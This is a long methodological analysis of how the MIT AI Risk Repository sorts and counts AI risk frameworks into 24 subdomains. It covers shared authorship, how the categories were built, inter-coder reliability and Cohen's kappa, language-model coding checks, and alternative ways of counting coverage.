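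Long lists overlap more than short ones even by chance. If three people picked 13, 13 and 15 of the 24 subdomains at random, their CCA would be around 43%. The Weidinger papers' CCA is far higher, so chance does not explain their similarity.

A high CCA still does not prove that anyone copied. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), by Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, classifies 499 reported incidents involving AI. It and Weidinger's 2023 paper cover 17 subdomains between them and share 13, an overlap of 76%. The same marks could appear because the incidents match what Weidinger and colleagues had predicted, or because Li and colleagues had earlier lists in mind when they sorted the incidents.

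### Counting each family once

The simplest way to correct for families is to merge each one into a single framework, which gets a mark if any member had one. Merging the five families removes six frameworks and leaves 66.

| Subdomain | Counted separately | Families merged |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 2 of 72 (2.8%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 5 of 72 (6.9%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
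| Unequal performance across groups | 12 of 72 (16.7%) | 10 of 66 (15.2%) |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 12 of 72 (16.7%) | 12 of 66 (18.2%) |
| Devaluation of human effort | 23 of 72 (31.9%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) |
| Environmental harm | 27 of 72 (37.5%) | 24 of 66 (36.4%) |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 43 of 72 (59.7%) | 38 of 66 (57.6%) |

The correction makes little difference. Every subdomain moves by less than four percentage points, and AI welfare and multi-agent risks remain the two rarest by a wide margin. The only change near the bottom of the table is that unequal performance is now third rarest alone, instead of tied with pollution of the information ecosystem. Unequal performance loses two marks because all three Weidinger papers mention it, while pollution of the information ecosystem loses none.

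The effect is small partly because merging a duplicate removes its mentions from the count and also removes one framework from the total. A subdomain's share falls only if it appears in a larger proportion of the duplicates than of the whole collection. Environmental harm appeared in half of the six duplicates and 37.5% of all frameworks, so its share fell slightly. Subdomains that rarely appear in the duplicates gain share instead, which is why AI welfare rises by a fraction of a point with no new mentions.

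The result also depends on which frameworks are counted as one family. Two papers on the safety of language models, by Deng and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, have the same five authors, and their overlap is 83%. Two of the five also worked on a third framework, the SafetyBench benchmark. Merging these three as well would leave 64 frameworks. Environmental harm would then appear in 24 of them, or 37.5%, the same share as before any merging.

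A stricter rule could merge all frameworks that share any author, but it would soon join largely unrelated documents. Marchal co-wrote Weidinger's 2023 paper and a DeepMind paper on testing models for extreme risks. Garfinkel co-wrote that DeepMind paper and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Mazeika co-wrote the 2024 edition and both Hendrycks papers. These shared authors would merge three of the five families into one, even though Weidinger's papers are mostly about the social harms of language models and Hendrycks's are about catastrophes.

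### Agreement and copying

Shared authors are the easiest sign of dependence to spot, but frameworks by different people can also repeat one another. Slattery and colleagues report that 20 of the 74 documents are narrative reviews or surveys of existing literature and seven are systematic reviews, so more than a third of the collection compiles other people's work. Another 32 do not describe their method in any detail, so it is hard to tell where their categories came from.

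A survey that includes environmental harm only because Weidinger and colleagues did may add very little, since its mark records their judgment a second time. But people who borrow a category have often considered whether it belongs. For example, the generative AI profile by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers ten subdomains, nine of which are among the 13 in Weidinger's 2022 paper. Even if the institute's staff started with that paper, they left out some of its categories, such as job losses and inequality, and added lack of transparency. Those choices reflect their own judgment, so it is reasonable to count the profile separately.

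A single document can combine the views of many organizations and still get only one mark. Zeng and colleagues compiled their list from regulations in the United States, the European Union and China and from the policies of 16 AI developers. If these governments and companies had each published a framework, they could have contributed 19 marks to a subdomain instead of one. Merging families keeps the same authors from being counted several times, but the document share doesn't adjust for documents that draw on many organizations.

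Repetition is most convincing when the documents rest on different evidence. Li and colleagues used 499 incidents, and the research organization MITRE used 135 incidents involving chatbots for its report. If both found the same harm, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two surveys with the same bibliography, provided the two sets of incidents overlap little. The database could make such comparisons easier by recording what each framework is based on and which earlier frameworks it draws from.

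Whether frameworks copy one another's omissions matters more for measuring coverage gaps. An author who starts from an existing list is likely to leave out whatever that list left out. Weidinger's three papers all lack the same nine subdomains, including AI welfare and multi-agent risks, probably because one decision about scope carried over from paper to paper. The 70 frameworks that do not mention AI welfare therefore do not reflect 70 separate decisions to exclude it. Merging the five families reduces the number only to 64, but it would fall further if anyone could trace which surveys followed earlier ones.

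Discounting second-hand mentions could also make the gap look larger. Both frameworks that mention AI welfare compile earlier literature, so counting only first-hand contributions would exclude both and leave AI welfare with no mentions.

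## Drawing up the categories

To count how many frameworks mention a risk, the MIT team had to decide which of its 1,725 entries describe the same kind of risk. It grouped them into the 24 subdomains of its Domain Taxonomy. A team that drew the boundaries differently would have found different gaps in the same documents.

### Best-fit framework synthesis

Researchers can sort a large body of text by assigning each passage to one of an existing set of categories. This is quick, but some passages may not fit. They can also build categories from patterns in the passages, which is slow when there are hundreds. Slattery and colleagues combined the two approaches using a method called *best-fit framework synthesis*. Carroll, Booth and Cooper published a worked example of the method in 2011, in a review of people's views on taking substances that might prevent cancer, and Carroll and other colleagues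 refined it in 2013.

The MIT team followed these steps:

1. Collect the published frameworks on the subject and choose the one that best suits the purpose.
2. Code entries using its categories.
3. Look for common themes among the entries that do not fit.
4. Add, rename or restructure categories to make room for those themes.
5. Repeat with more entries until the scheme can hold all the relevant ones.

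Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework acts as a "lens" through which coders see everything else. They tried to limit the framework's influence by coding the exact wording of each entry instead of guessing what its authors meant. This probably helped, but coders still have to match the wording to a list of categories, and they only notice a missing category when an entry clearly fits none of the existing ones.

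### From 20 categories to 24

The team started with Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models. It was highly cited, had gone through several versions and included categories common in other frameworks. Its six areas became the first six domains of the MIT scheme, some under new names. Alexander Saeri, a co-author, then coded the 777 entries of the original database in three rounds and discussed the results with colleagues after each round.

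| Stage | Entries coded | Categories at the lower level | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger's taxonomy | – | 20 | Starting point |
| First round | 100 | 24 | New area for system safety and failures; new categories for security, governance failure and competitive pressure |
| Second round | 100 more | 22 | Autonomous weapons lose their own category; two kinds of discrimination merge; labels widen beyond language models |
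| Third round | Remaining 577 | 23 | Dangerous capabilities split from AI pursuing its own goals |
| April 2025 update | – | 24 | Multi-agent risks added |

The entries that most often failed to fit Weidinger's taxonomy concerned technical failures, AI safety and attacks on AI systems. This is unsurprising, since the taxonomy is mainly about how language models affect their users and society. The team added a seventh area for safety and failures, and grouped security with privacy.

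The team also put AI welfare in the seventh area. The fit isn't obvious, but they reasoned that "safety" could mean protecting AI systems from people as well as people from AI systems. Slattery and colleagues say they added it in the second round, but their list of categories after the first round already includes "AI sentience and rights". They called the theme minor but created a category for it, which later received the lowest score in the table.

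The 577 entries in the third round led to a split in an existing category but no entirely new subject. This is good evidence that the scheme covered most of what the original 43 documents discussed, but weaker evidence that the category boundaries were in the right places, because one person did the coding and an entry can fit a broad category without being easy to find there.

### The advantage of being first

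Weidinger's 2022 paper is also one of the 72 documents in the count. It is marked as covering 13 subdomains, compared with a median of 8, and those 13 grew out of its own categories. The team added the other 11 later. Its high score is therefore partly a result of the method, so we can't take it as independent evidence that the paper is unusually thorough.

Based on the marks in Slattery and colleagues' table, an inherited subdomain appears in 42% of documents on average, and an added one in 28%. Leaving out all three Weidinger papers narrows the difference only slightly, to 39% against 28%.

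Starting from Weidinger's taxonomy could explain some of this difference, since coders may more readily recognize risks that were on the original list. But the team chose that taxonomy partly because its categories were common elsewhere, so we would expect them to have high coverage even if the coding were perfect. The two rarest subdomains, AI welfare and multi-agent risks, also pull down the average for the added group, which would be 33% without them.

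Repeating the synthesis from a different starting framework would directly test how much the starting framework matters. The taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues would suit this test because it covers all 11 of the added subdomains but only 7 of the 13 inherited ones. If the same subjects were still rare, the choice of framework would matter little.

### Merging hides gaps and splitting creates them

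Unequal performance across groups, such as a speech recognizer that works poorly for some accents, is one of four subdomains that appear in 20% of documents or fewer. All 12 documents that mention it also mention unfair discrimination, which appears in 63% of documents. If the team had merged the two, the combined subdomain would also appear in 63%, and there would be three apparent gaps instead of four.

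Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human oversight, had their own category after the first round of coding, listed directly below AI sentience and rights. That category was gone after the second round, and Slattery and colleagues do not mention the change in their account of that round. Autonomous weapons now belong to a subdomain that also covers malware, biological and chemical weapons, and other ways of causing mass harm.

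That subdomain appears in 60% of documents, so it looks well covered, but the table doesn't show how many of those 43 documents discuss autonomous weapons. Slattery and colleagues cite three when describing such weapons, as examples, not as a complete count. Autonomous weapons would appear in 4% of documents, less often than multi-agent risks, if only three discussed them, but would be among the most common subjects if 30 did.

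Slattery and colleagues treat these weapons as a form of misuse on the grounds that the risk usually comes from deliberate decisions by the people in charge of them, though they accept that a weapon may malfunction or escape control, as other AI systems can. This is a reasonable way to classify weapons by cause, but it puts an accidental attack by a military drone in the same subdomain as a terrorist's use of AI to design a pathogen, even though different people would work on preventing them.

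The MIT scheme also combines disinformation with illegitimate surveillance and censorship, which are separate categories in Weidinger's taxonomy. The combined subdomain appears in 51% of documents, but a reader has to search the entries to find out how many of them discuss surveillance.

Splitting a category has the opposite effect. The team divided "AI pursuing its own goals" because it mixed how a system behaves with what it is capable of, such as persuading people or developing weapons. The two resulting subdomains appear in 49% and 26% of documents, and at least one of them appears in 37 of the 72 documents, or 51%. The split barely changed the older category's score, but it created a new category that is the sixth rarest in the table, even though the documents' coverage of dangerous capabilities had not changed.

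The team adapted the Causal Taxonomy from Yampolskiy's 2016 paper in the same way, and it also merges two codes. An early version had one code for risks that could arise both before and after deployment, and another for risks whose timing was unclear. To simplify the scheme, the team put both under "other", so the totals no longer show whether an author considered the whole life of an AI system or did not mention timing.

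### Where harm to animals went

A risk can also be hard to find because it never had a category. Coghlan and Parker's paper on animals, which joined the database in December 2024, counts only toward environmental harm, a subdomain that 26 other documents also mention.

How well harm to animals fits under environmental harm depends on the definition. The definition in the *Patterns* paper mentions only energy use and hardware. The MIT AI Risk Repository's website puts "such as" before the same examples, which leaves room for other kinds of harm. But an AI system that helps a farm confine more animals would harm them directly even if it ran on clean energy.

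The timing may explain why the team did not create a category. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative added the paper, it described adding or removing categories as a "stretch goal" for 2025, so the new entries had to go into the existing 23 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues say that they repeated their coding and revision as they found new frameworks. In this case, an entire paper on a subject did not lead to a new category, although a minor theme in the original documents had led to one.

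Uuk and colleagues also include animals, in the same category as AI systems capable of suffering. Each entry can have only one subdomain, so marking this entry as AI welfare leaves the part about animals unrecorded.

If harm to animals had its own subdomain, it would therefore appear in at least two documents, the same number as AI welfare. It might appear in more, since other frameworks could mention animals in entries filed elsewhere. If the team had instead adopted Uuk and colleagues' broader category, harms to non-humans would appear in at least three documents, or 4%. All three arrangements are defensible, but under the present one readers learn that AI welfare is neglected but nothing about animals.

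### Broad and narrow domains

Slattery and colleagues also report how many documents mention each of the seven domains. A document counts as mentioning a domain if it has an entry anywhere in that domain, so a broader domain is easier to mention.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 77% |
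| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% |

The ranking follows the number of subdomains exactly. Misinformation comes last, 30 percentage points behind socioeconomic and environmental harm. That domain includes job losses, concentration of power, arms races, weak regulation, copyright and carbon emissions, so a framework on almost any aspect of AI and society will touch on at least one of them.

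The socioeconomic domain has six subdomains and misinformation has two, so we can compare misinformation with each of the 15 possible pairs of socioeconomic subdomains. On average, 51% of documents mention at least one subdomain in a pair, which is close to the 47% for misinformation. Most of the 30-point difference between the domains therefore disappears when both have two subdomains.

The number of subdomains is only a rough guide to a domain's breadth. If the team split false information into medical and political falsehoods, the misinformation domain would have three subdomains but still appear in 47% of documents. Its share would rise only if it included additional risks. For example, moving disinformation into it from the misuse domain would make misinformation look much better covered.

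### Did anyone recode the older documents?

The team added the multi-agent subdomain after it had coded most of the collection, which raises a different problem. In its summary of the April 2025 update, Burges Salmon attributes the addition to recent research on complex interactions between AI agents. The Hammond report, added to the database in the same update, appears to have shaped the subdomain's definition.

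Slattery and colleagues describe the subdomain using the report's division into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. According to *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the report its staff published, AI systems that miscoordinate share a goal but fail to cooperate, whereas those in conflict have different goals. In Slattery and colleagues' example of miscoordination, driving models trained on American and Indian customs for yielding to emergency vehicles block traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although they share the goal of clearing the road.

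All five documents with a mark in this subdomain are among the 18 added in or after that update. If the five were scattered at random among the 72 usable documents, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,600. So this is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it could reflect either what earlier authors left out or where coders had already filed their entries.

Recoding the older entries would have settled the matter, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether the team did this. In the second round of the original coding, Saeri reviewed the entries from the first round. Slattery and colleagues describe no similar check for the multi-agent subdomain, which was added after the third round, where their detailed history of the scheme ends. They say in general terms that they repeated the process for new frameworks, which could mean that they reread the old entries, or only that they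 revised the categories and coded the new entries.

The percentages also suggest that there was no large-scale recoding between April and December 2025. In an earlier version of the paper, which included 65 documents, 5% of the usable documents (3 of 63) covered multi-agent risks. This matches the three new documents from April 2025, with none from the older ones. The next update added two more, both new. The older documents' marks in other subdomains also seem unchanged, since the first 65 documents in the final table reproduce the earlier percentages for AI pursuing its own goals (48%) and dangerous capabilities (25%). The percentages don't show what happened in April, when the new category first became available.

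Two of the older documents would be especially useful to reread. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covers 16 subdomains, more than any other document in the original database. Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of society-wide risks, is marked as covering weapons and mass harm, competitive dynamics, governance failure, and lack of capability or robustness. Slattery and colleagues class it as a framework that sorts risks by how they arise rather than by type of harm, and they found entries from such frameworks hard to fit into narrower categories. Any discussion of interacting systems would be easy to miss among such entries.

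Neither document has a mark for multi-agent risks. If both should have one, the share would rise from 7% to 10%. For multi-agent risks to overtake the next two subdomains, which appear in 12 documents each, a recoder would have to find misfiled entries in at least eight older documents, about one in seven of the 54 usable documents in the database before the update. The claim that few of these frameworks discuss multi-agent risks could hold even with a fair amount of misfiling, although the exact figure of 7% might change.

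If nobody checked the older documents for multi-agent risks, those documents arguably shouldn't count as omitting them. The fairer figure would then be the 28% for documents added since the category became available, slightly above the figure for dangerous capabilities. But the 28% is also biased, because those documents are more recent and include a report devoted to multi-agent risks. Rereading the older documents would be better than choosing between 7% and 28%.

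### What makes a good set of categories

Slattery and colleagues judge earlier AI risk frameworks by standards from *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (2013), by Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann. They find that the frameworks' categories overlap, leave things out or are too numerous. They also find that the frameworks rest on arbitrary criteria, do not change as the subject develops, and describe risks without explaining them.

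The MIT scheme does well on some of these points. It has few enough categories to fit on a page, the team can extend it, and the Causal Taxonomy covers how risks arise. But some of its categories overlap, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the definitions of dangerous capabilities and the weapons subdomain both include weapons development, so two coders could reasonably file the same entry differently.

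It is harder to judge whether the scheme leaves things out. About 13% of the entries have no domain, but some of these are too vague for any scheme to place. Harm to animals is a clearer failure. Those entries do have a domain, but a category that takes in everything loosely related to it can make a scheme look complete.

Adding a category lets the team record risks that earlier authors overlooked, but older and newer documents then can't be compared unless someone recodes the older ones. Inconsistent numbering can also cause errors. In the journal paper, subdomain 4.2 is weapons and cyberattacks, but on the project's website it is fraud, so anyone who combines the two sources by number will mix up these categories.

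No rule determines how broad the categories should be, but the choice affects the measured coverage. The average document covers 67% of the seven domains but only 35% of the 24 subdomains. A single category called "AI risk" would appear in every usable document, while a separate category for every entry would make every risk look neglected. Broad categories are easier to apply consistently and give more stable percentages, but they can hide a subject that hardly anyone discusses. Narrow categories can reveal such a subject, but they contain fewer entries and lead to more disputes over where an entry belongs.

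How broad a category should be depends on how the results will be used. Diplomats negotiating limits on autonomous weapons need to know how many frameworks discuss those weapons, and a figure that includes malware is of little use to them. The broader category may be enough for a company checking whether it has considered misuse at all. Because the MIT team kept each entry's original wording, other researchers can regroup the entries and see which gaps remain when the categories are drawn differently.

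## Assigning entries to categories, and how reliably it is done

Someone has to read each entry and choose which category it belongs in. The AI welfare figure appears to depend on how only three entries were categorized, so categorizing one of them differently could change it.

### One coder and one category

Slattery and colleagues report that three team members coded the entries, with one person coding each entry from its exact wording and discussing it with the others where necessary. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the coder for later updates flags unclear entries for the core team to discuss. Flagging helps with entries the coder finds difficult, but a coder who confidently picks the wrong category has no reason to flag the entry.

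Coders assigned a domain to 87% of the entries and judged that the other 219 had too little detail or did not fit the team's definition of a risk. That decision is also subjective, and it could greatly affect a rare category. If another coder placed just three of the 219 under AI welfare, that category would probably double in size.

Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether independent users would choose the same codes. They list this as a limitation and recommend a test with coders from outside the team. The agreement figures in their paper, such as the 91% from the screening trial, measure agreement on which documents to include, not on how to code them.

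Extra coders help find ambiguous definitions, as they did with the Causal Taxonomy. Three people tested an early version and found that "unclear" was easy to confuse with "unintentional", so they renamed it. They also struggled to decide what counted as the "cause" of a risk, and replaced the question with a narrower one about who or what had acted. Saeri alone coded the original entries for the Domain Taxonomy, so he and his colleagues had less chance to discover that they read a definition differently.

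The AI welfare entries may contain an inconsistency of this sort. The coders recorded AI as the cause of the risk in the robot-rights passage, but recorded humans as the cause in two-thirds of the category's entries. The wording of the passages might justify the difference, or the coders might have understood the question differently. A second set of codes would help show which explanation is right.

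### Where AI-generated disinformation goes

The rule that each entry goes only in its most relevant category affects risks that cut across domains, such as AI-generated disinformation. The MIT scheme puts falsehoods spread deliberately under misuse and falsehoods a system produces by accident under misinformation. The coders seem to have kept to this distinction, since they marked 89% of the entries on disinformation, surveillance and influence as intentional, compared with 9% of those on false or misleading information.

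Allowing only one category per entry may make misinformation look less common than it is. It appears in 34 of the 72 usable documents (47%). Another 15, including both editions of the International AI Safety Report, have an entry under disinformation, surveillance and influence but none under misinformation. If coders could have assigned an entry to both categories, misinformation might have appeared in as many as 49 documents (68%). The number would probably be lower, because some of the 15 may discuss only surveillance or censorship. Other domains would also gain from multiple codes, so the effect on the ranking is hard to predict.

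The effect depends partly on how an author organizes a document. A framework with separate entries for accidental and deliberate falsehoods gets a mark in both domains, while one that covers both in a single paragraph gets a mark in only one. Short frameworks therefore lose more marks than long ones, and risks that span several categories lose more than risks that fit within one.

AI welfare could be undercounted in this way too. An entry on the legal status of AI systems might cover both who is liable when a system causes harm and whether the system has rights of its own. The coder would have to choose between governance failure and AI welfare, and would probably choose governance failure if the entry were mostly about liability.

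Allowing several codes per entry would solve this problem but create others. In *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI incidents, a language model could give each text up to five labels. It assigned 23,994 labels to 6,893 texts, or about 3.5 each. If coders gave risk entries as many labels, many categories would look well covered, and a category might be marked as covered because of a passing remark. Agreement would also be harder to measure, since two coders might share two labels and differ on a third.

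As a compromise, coders could record one main code and any secondary codes, and report the two counts separately. The existing figures would stay comparable, and readers could see which risks appear mostly as side issues. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) suggests a similar approach for AI incident reports, in which a language model would score the relevance of every domain instead of choosing one.

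### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of *inter-rater agreement*, or how often independent coders give the same entry the same code, is a percentage. If two coders match on 80 of 100 entries, their agreement is 80%. But some matches happen by chance, especially when one answer is much more common than the others. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

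κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, p_e, is how often the coders would match if each assigned codes at random but used every category as often as they did in the real coding. We calculate it by multiplying the two coders' rates for each category and adding the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

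*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) divides failures in the measurement of AI systems into six classes. An engineer and the paper's author independently classified 20 incidents and agreed on all of them. The agreement expected by chance was 0.21, so kappa was (1 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21) = 1. If they had agreed on 16, with the same chance agreement, kappa would have been (0.80 − 0.21)/(1 − 0.21), or about 0.75. Twenty incidents are too few to rule out occasional disagreement, because two coders who disagree on 5% of incidents in the long run would still agree on all 20 about 36% of the time.

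For the MIT scheme as a whole, the correction for chance agreement would be small. Judging by the share of entries in each category, two coders choosing at random would pick the same subdomain about 5% of the time and the same domain about 17% of the time. The correction matters much more when measuring agreement on a single rare category.

### Why rare categories are the hard case

Suppose two coders read 1,000 entries and decide whether each is about AI welfare. Each coder selects three entries, but their selections have only one entry in common.

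| | Second coder: AI welfare | Second coder: something else |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: AI welfare | 1 | 2 |
| First coder: something else | 2 | 995 |

They agree on 996 entries, or 99.6%. But each said "something else" 99.7% of the time, so the expected agreement is already very high:

p_e = (0.003 × 0.003) + (0.997 × 0.997) = 0.994018

κ = (0.996 − 0.994018) / (1 − 0.994018) ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 0.33 is only "fair" on a widely used scale. The 99.6% agreement comes almost entirely from the 995 entries that neither coder thought were about AI welfare. The coders agreed on one of the five entries that at least one of them marked. If each had marked 300 entries and they had still disagreed on only four, agreement would again be 99.6%, but kappa would be 0.99.

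Kappa is also unstable when it depends on so few entries:

| Entries both coders mark, out of three each | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 |

One entry can move the result from "fair" to "substantial" agreement, so a kappa calculated for AI welfare alone would be a poor guide to how well the same coders would agree on new entries.

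A high agreement score for the whole scheme is weak evidence that its small categories are coded reliably. If AI welfare has three entries, a second coder could reject all three, match the original codes everywhere else, and still reach 99.8% agreement across the 1,506 coded entries.

Researchers often test reliability on a random sample, which is likely to miss a rare category altogether. If a second person coded a random tenth of the MIT team's entries, the sample would have a 73% chance of including none of the three. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI incidents involving children, measures agreement on 150 of its 1,331 incidents. Only two of the 1,331 are in its category for human rights and civil liberties, and a random sample of 150 would have a 79% chance of including neither. The study sensibly describes that category as too rare to characterize.

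The document share for AI welfare is just as sensitive. If a second coder moved Uuk and colleagues' entry on harms to non-humans to environmental harm, where the MIT team put the paper on animals, the share could fall from 2.8% to 1.4%. If the coder found one overlooked passage in another document, it would rise to 4.2%. The broader finding that few frameworks mention AI welfare is much less sensitive to coding errors. AI welfare would match the next category above multi-agent risks, which appears in 12 documents, only if coders had missed the subject in ten more documents.

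### Testing the codes with language models and people

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) come close to the test that the MIT team has not done. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the definitions of the seven domains and asked it to classify the entries in an earlier version of the repository, which they describe as holding 967 risks. GPT-4o chose the same domain as the MIT coders 83% of the time. If it used each domain about as often as the coders did, that would be a kappa of roughly 0.8.

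Rao and colleagues also report a macro-averaged F1 score of 81%. An F1 score combines the share of a category's entries that the model finds with the share of its choices for that category that are correct. Macro-averaging gives every category equal weight, so the model can't get a high score just by doing well on the largest ones.

This is encouraging, since an outsider working from the published definitions can mostly reproduce the codes. But the test only covers domains, so a model could confuse AI welfare with multi-agent risks every time without lowering its score, because both are in the domain for system safety and failures. GPT-4o is also an older model, and a newer one might do better.

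Most of the disagreements involved entries that GPT-4o classified as misuse (32), misinformation (26) or system safety and failures (22). One entry describes someone using a system for a purpose its creators did not intend, which GPT-4o classified as misuse and the MIT coders had classified as system safety. Another entry lists false information, discrimination and privacy leaks in one sentence. GPT-4o classified it as misinformation, while the MIT coders had classified it as discrimination.

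Rao and colleagues argue that such cases are not necessarily errors, because the categories overlap and both answers are reasonable. That is a fair way to judge the model, but if two reasonable coders would put the same entry in different domains, the totals used to find gaps depend partly on who did the coding.

In the same study, Rao and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify risks that developers had described in the documentation of their own models. Its answers matched human coding for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. When the researchers later reviewed the classifications in the whole catalog, they found fewer than 1% wrong. Corrections made before that review may explain some of the difference, but reviewers are also likely to accept a plausible category even if they would have chosen another themselves. Reviewing existing codes is therefore a weaker check than coding the entries again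 without seeing those codes.

Other researchers have applied the MIT categories to news reports. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to sort the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. From spot-checks, Mylius estimated that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. That estimate does not cover the choice of domain. He advised readers to treat the patterns in the data as illustrative.

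In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a pilot study of this approach. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents, then discussed them to reach a consensus on each. The team compared the classifications of eight language models with that consensus. For domains, most models matched the consensus nearly as often as the two reviewers had agreed with each other before their discussion. For subdomains, the models that fell short of the reviewers' level of agreement did so by about one incident.

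Ten incidents is a very small test for a project that has classified 1,600, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. As the team points out, one changed answer moves the score by ten percentage points. The ten consensus answers can also cover at most ten of the 24 subdomains, so at least 14 have no example.

The comparison with people also favors the models more than it appears to. Suppose each reviewer matches the consensus 80% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and when both are wrong they choose different categories. They will agree with each other only 64% of the time. A model that matches the consensus 65% of the time would beat this human baseline despite being less accurate than either reviewer. It would be fairer to compare the model and each reviewer with a consensus reached by other people.

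Still, perfect agreement is unrealistic. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), human raters judged whether incidents matched a given topic, a simpler task than choosing among 24 subdomains. Their average kappa was 0.56 for injuries involving autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for AI chatbots. The average kappa between a language model and the human raters was higher, at 0.69 and 0.81. This doesn't prove that the model was more accurate, since it may have tended to pick the most common reading.

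### How to make the coding more reliable

The most useful step would be for a second person to code a sample of entries without seeing the existing codes. Around 220 random entries, about one in seven of those coded, would be enough to estimate agreement to within about five percentage points if the true agreement rate is near the 83% that GPT-4o achieved. The sample should also include some of the 219 entries without a domain, to test whether coders agree about which entries they can classify.

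Double coding is more useful if coders use their disagreements to improve the rules. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of failures in systems that run AI models, two people coded about a fifth of 156 incidents using a draft rulebook. They discussed their disagreements and revised the rules before others coded the rest. A later check of 31 incidents found about 90% agreement and a kappa of 0.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.75 to 1.00. The task was easier than the MIT one because it had only four main categories, but the procedure would work for risk entries too.

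A codebook for the MIT scheme would need worked examples of borderline cases as well as definitions. It could say what to do when:

- an entry lists several harms without giving any of them priority
- someone uses a system in a way its designers did not intend, but without malice
- a passage discusses both an AI system's legal liability and its rights
- one category in a framework covers both animals and AI systems that might suffer

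Coders might still disagree with some rulings, but they would apply them consistently, and other researchers could see which counts would change under a different rule.

Rare categories need a separate check because random samples miss them. For AI welfare, someone could search all 1,725 entries, including those without a domain, for words such as "sentience", "consciousness", "suffering", "moral status" and "rights". Two people could then code the results independently, mixed with unrelated entries so that the coders don't know which category is under review. Searching for "rights" would bring up many entries about human rights, but the category has so few passages that finding a missed one is worth the extra sorting.

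A language model could code the whole database as a second reader. If it disagreed with the original coder as often as GPT-4o did, people would need to review about 250 entries. They would also need to check some of the entries where the two agreed, since both could make the same mistake.

For a rare category, the team should publish the number of entries that both coders assigned to it and the number that only one did, along with any kappa. A set of entries chosen for being close to AI welfare will have a much higher share of relevant entries than the whole database. This changes the agreement expected by chance, so the set's kappa can't be compared with one from a random sample.

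## Counting: shares of documents, shares of entries and their uncertainty

Once every entry has a code, the gaps one finds depend partly on whether one counts documents or entries. Multi-agent risks are the second-rarest of the 24 subdomains by number of documents, but they have about as many entries as false or misleading information, which appears in more than five times as many documents.

### Three ways to count

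The document share and the entry share are simple fractions:

document share = documents with at least one entry in the category / all documents

entry share = entries in the category / all entries

A third method, *fractional counting*, gives each document one vote and divides it among the document's entries:

fractional share = (1/D) × Σ (c/e)

Here D is the number of documents, e is the number of entries in a document, and c is the number of those entries that fall in the category. The sum runs over all documents. If a document has 30 entries and three are about privacy, privacy gets a tenth of that document's weight.

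Document shares depend heavily on broad documents. The 16 that cover at least half of the subdomains supply 39% of all the marks in the MIT team's table. Entry shares give more weight to documents that split risks into many entries. Fractional counting gives all documents equal weight overall, but a narrow document has a large effect on the few categories it covers.

Slattery and colleagues publish the first two shares for every subdomain. Their table of marks also allows a rough version of the third, which gives each document a total weight of one, split equally among the subdomains it covers. For example, the taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues covers 18 subdomains, so each receives a weight of 1/18. The Hammond report covers only multi-agent risks, so that subdomain receives the report's full weight.

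| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of entries | Fractional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% | 7.3% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% | 7.3% |
| Compromise of privacy | 56% | 5% | 6.8% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% | 8% | 8.1% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% | 5.3% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% | 7% | 6.7% |
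| Inequality and decline in employment quality | 44% | 4% | 4.0% |
| Power centralization | 41% | 4% | 3.9% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% | 5.8% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% | 4.4% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 37% | 5% | 4.1% |
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 34% | 7% | 4.4% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% | 3.8% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33% | 8% | 3.8% |
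| Overreliance and unsafe use | 33% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% | 3.7% |
| Lack of transparency | 30% | 3% | 3.4% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 4% | 3.1% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% | 3.7% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% | 2.4% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 1% | 1.4% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 16% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% | 1.8% |
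| AI welfare and rights | 3% | <1% | 0.2% |

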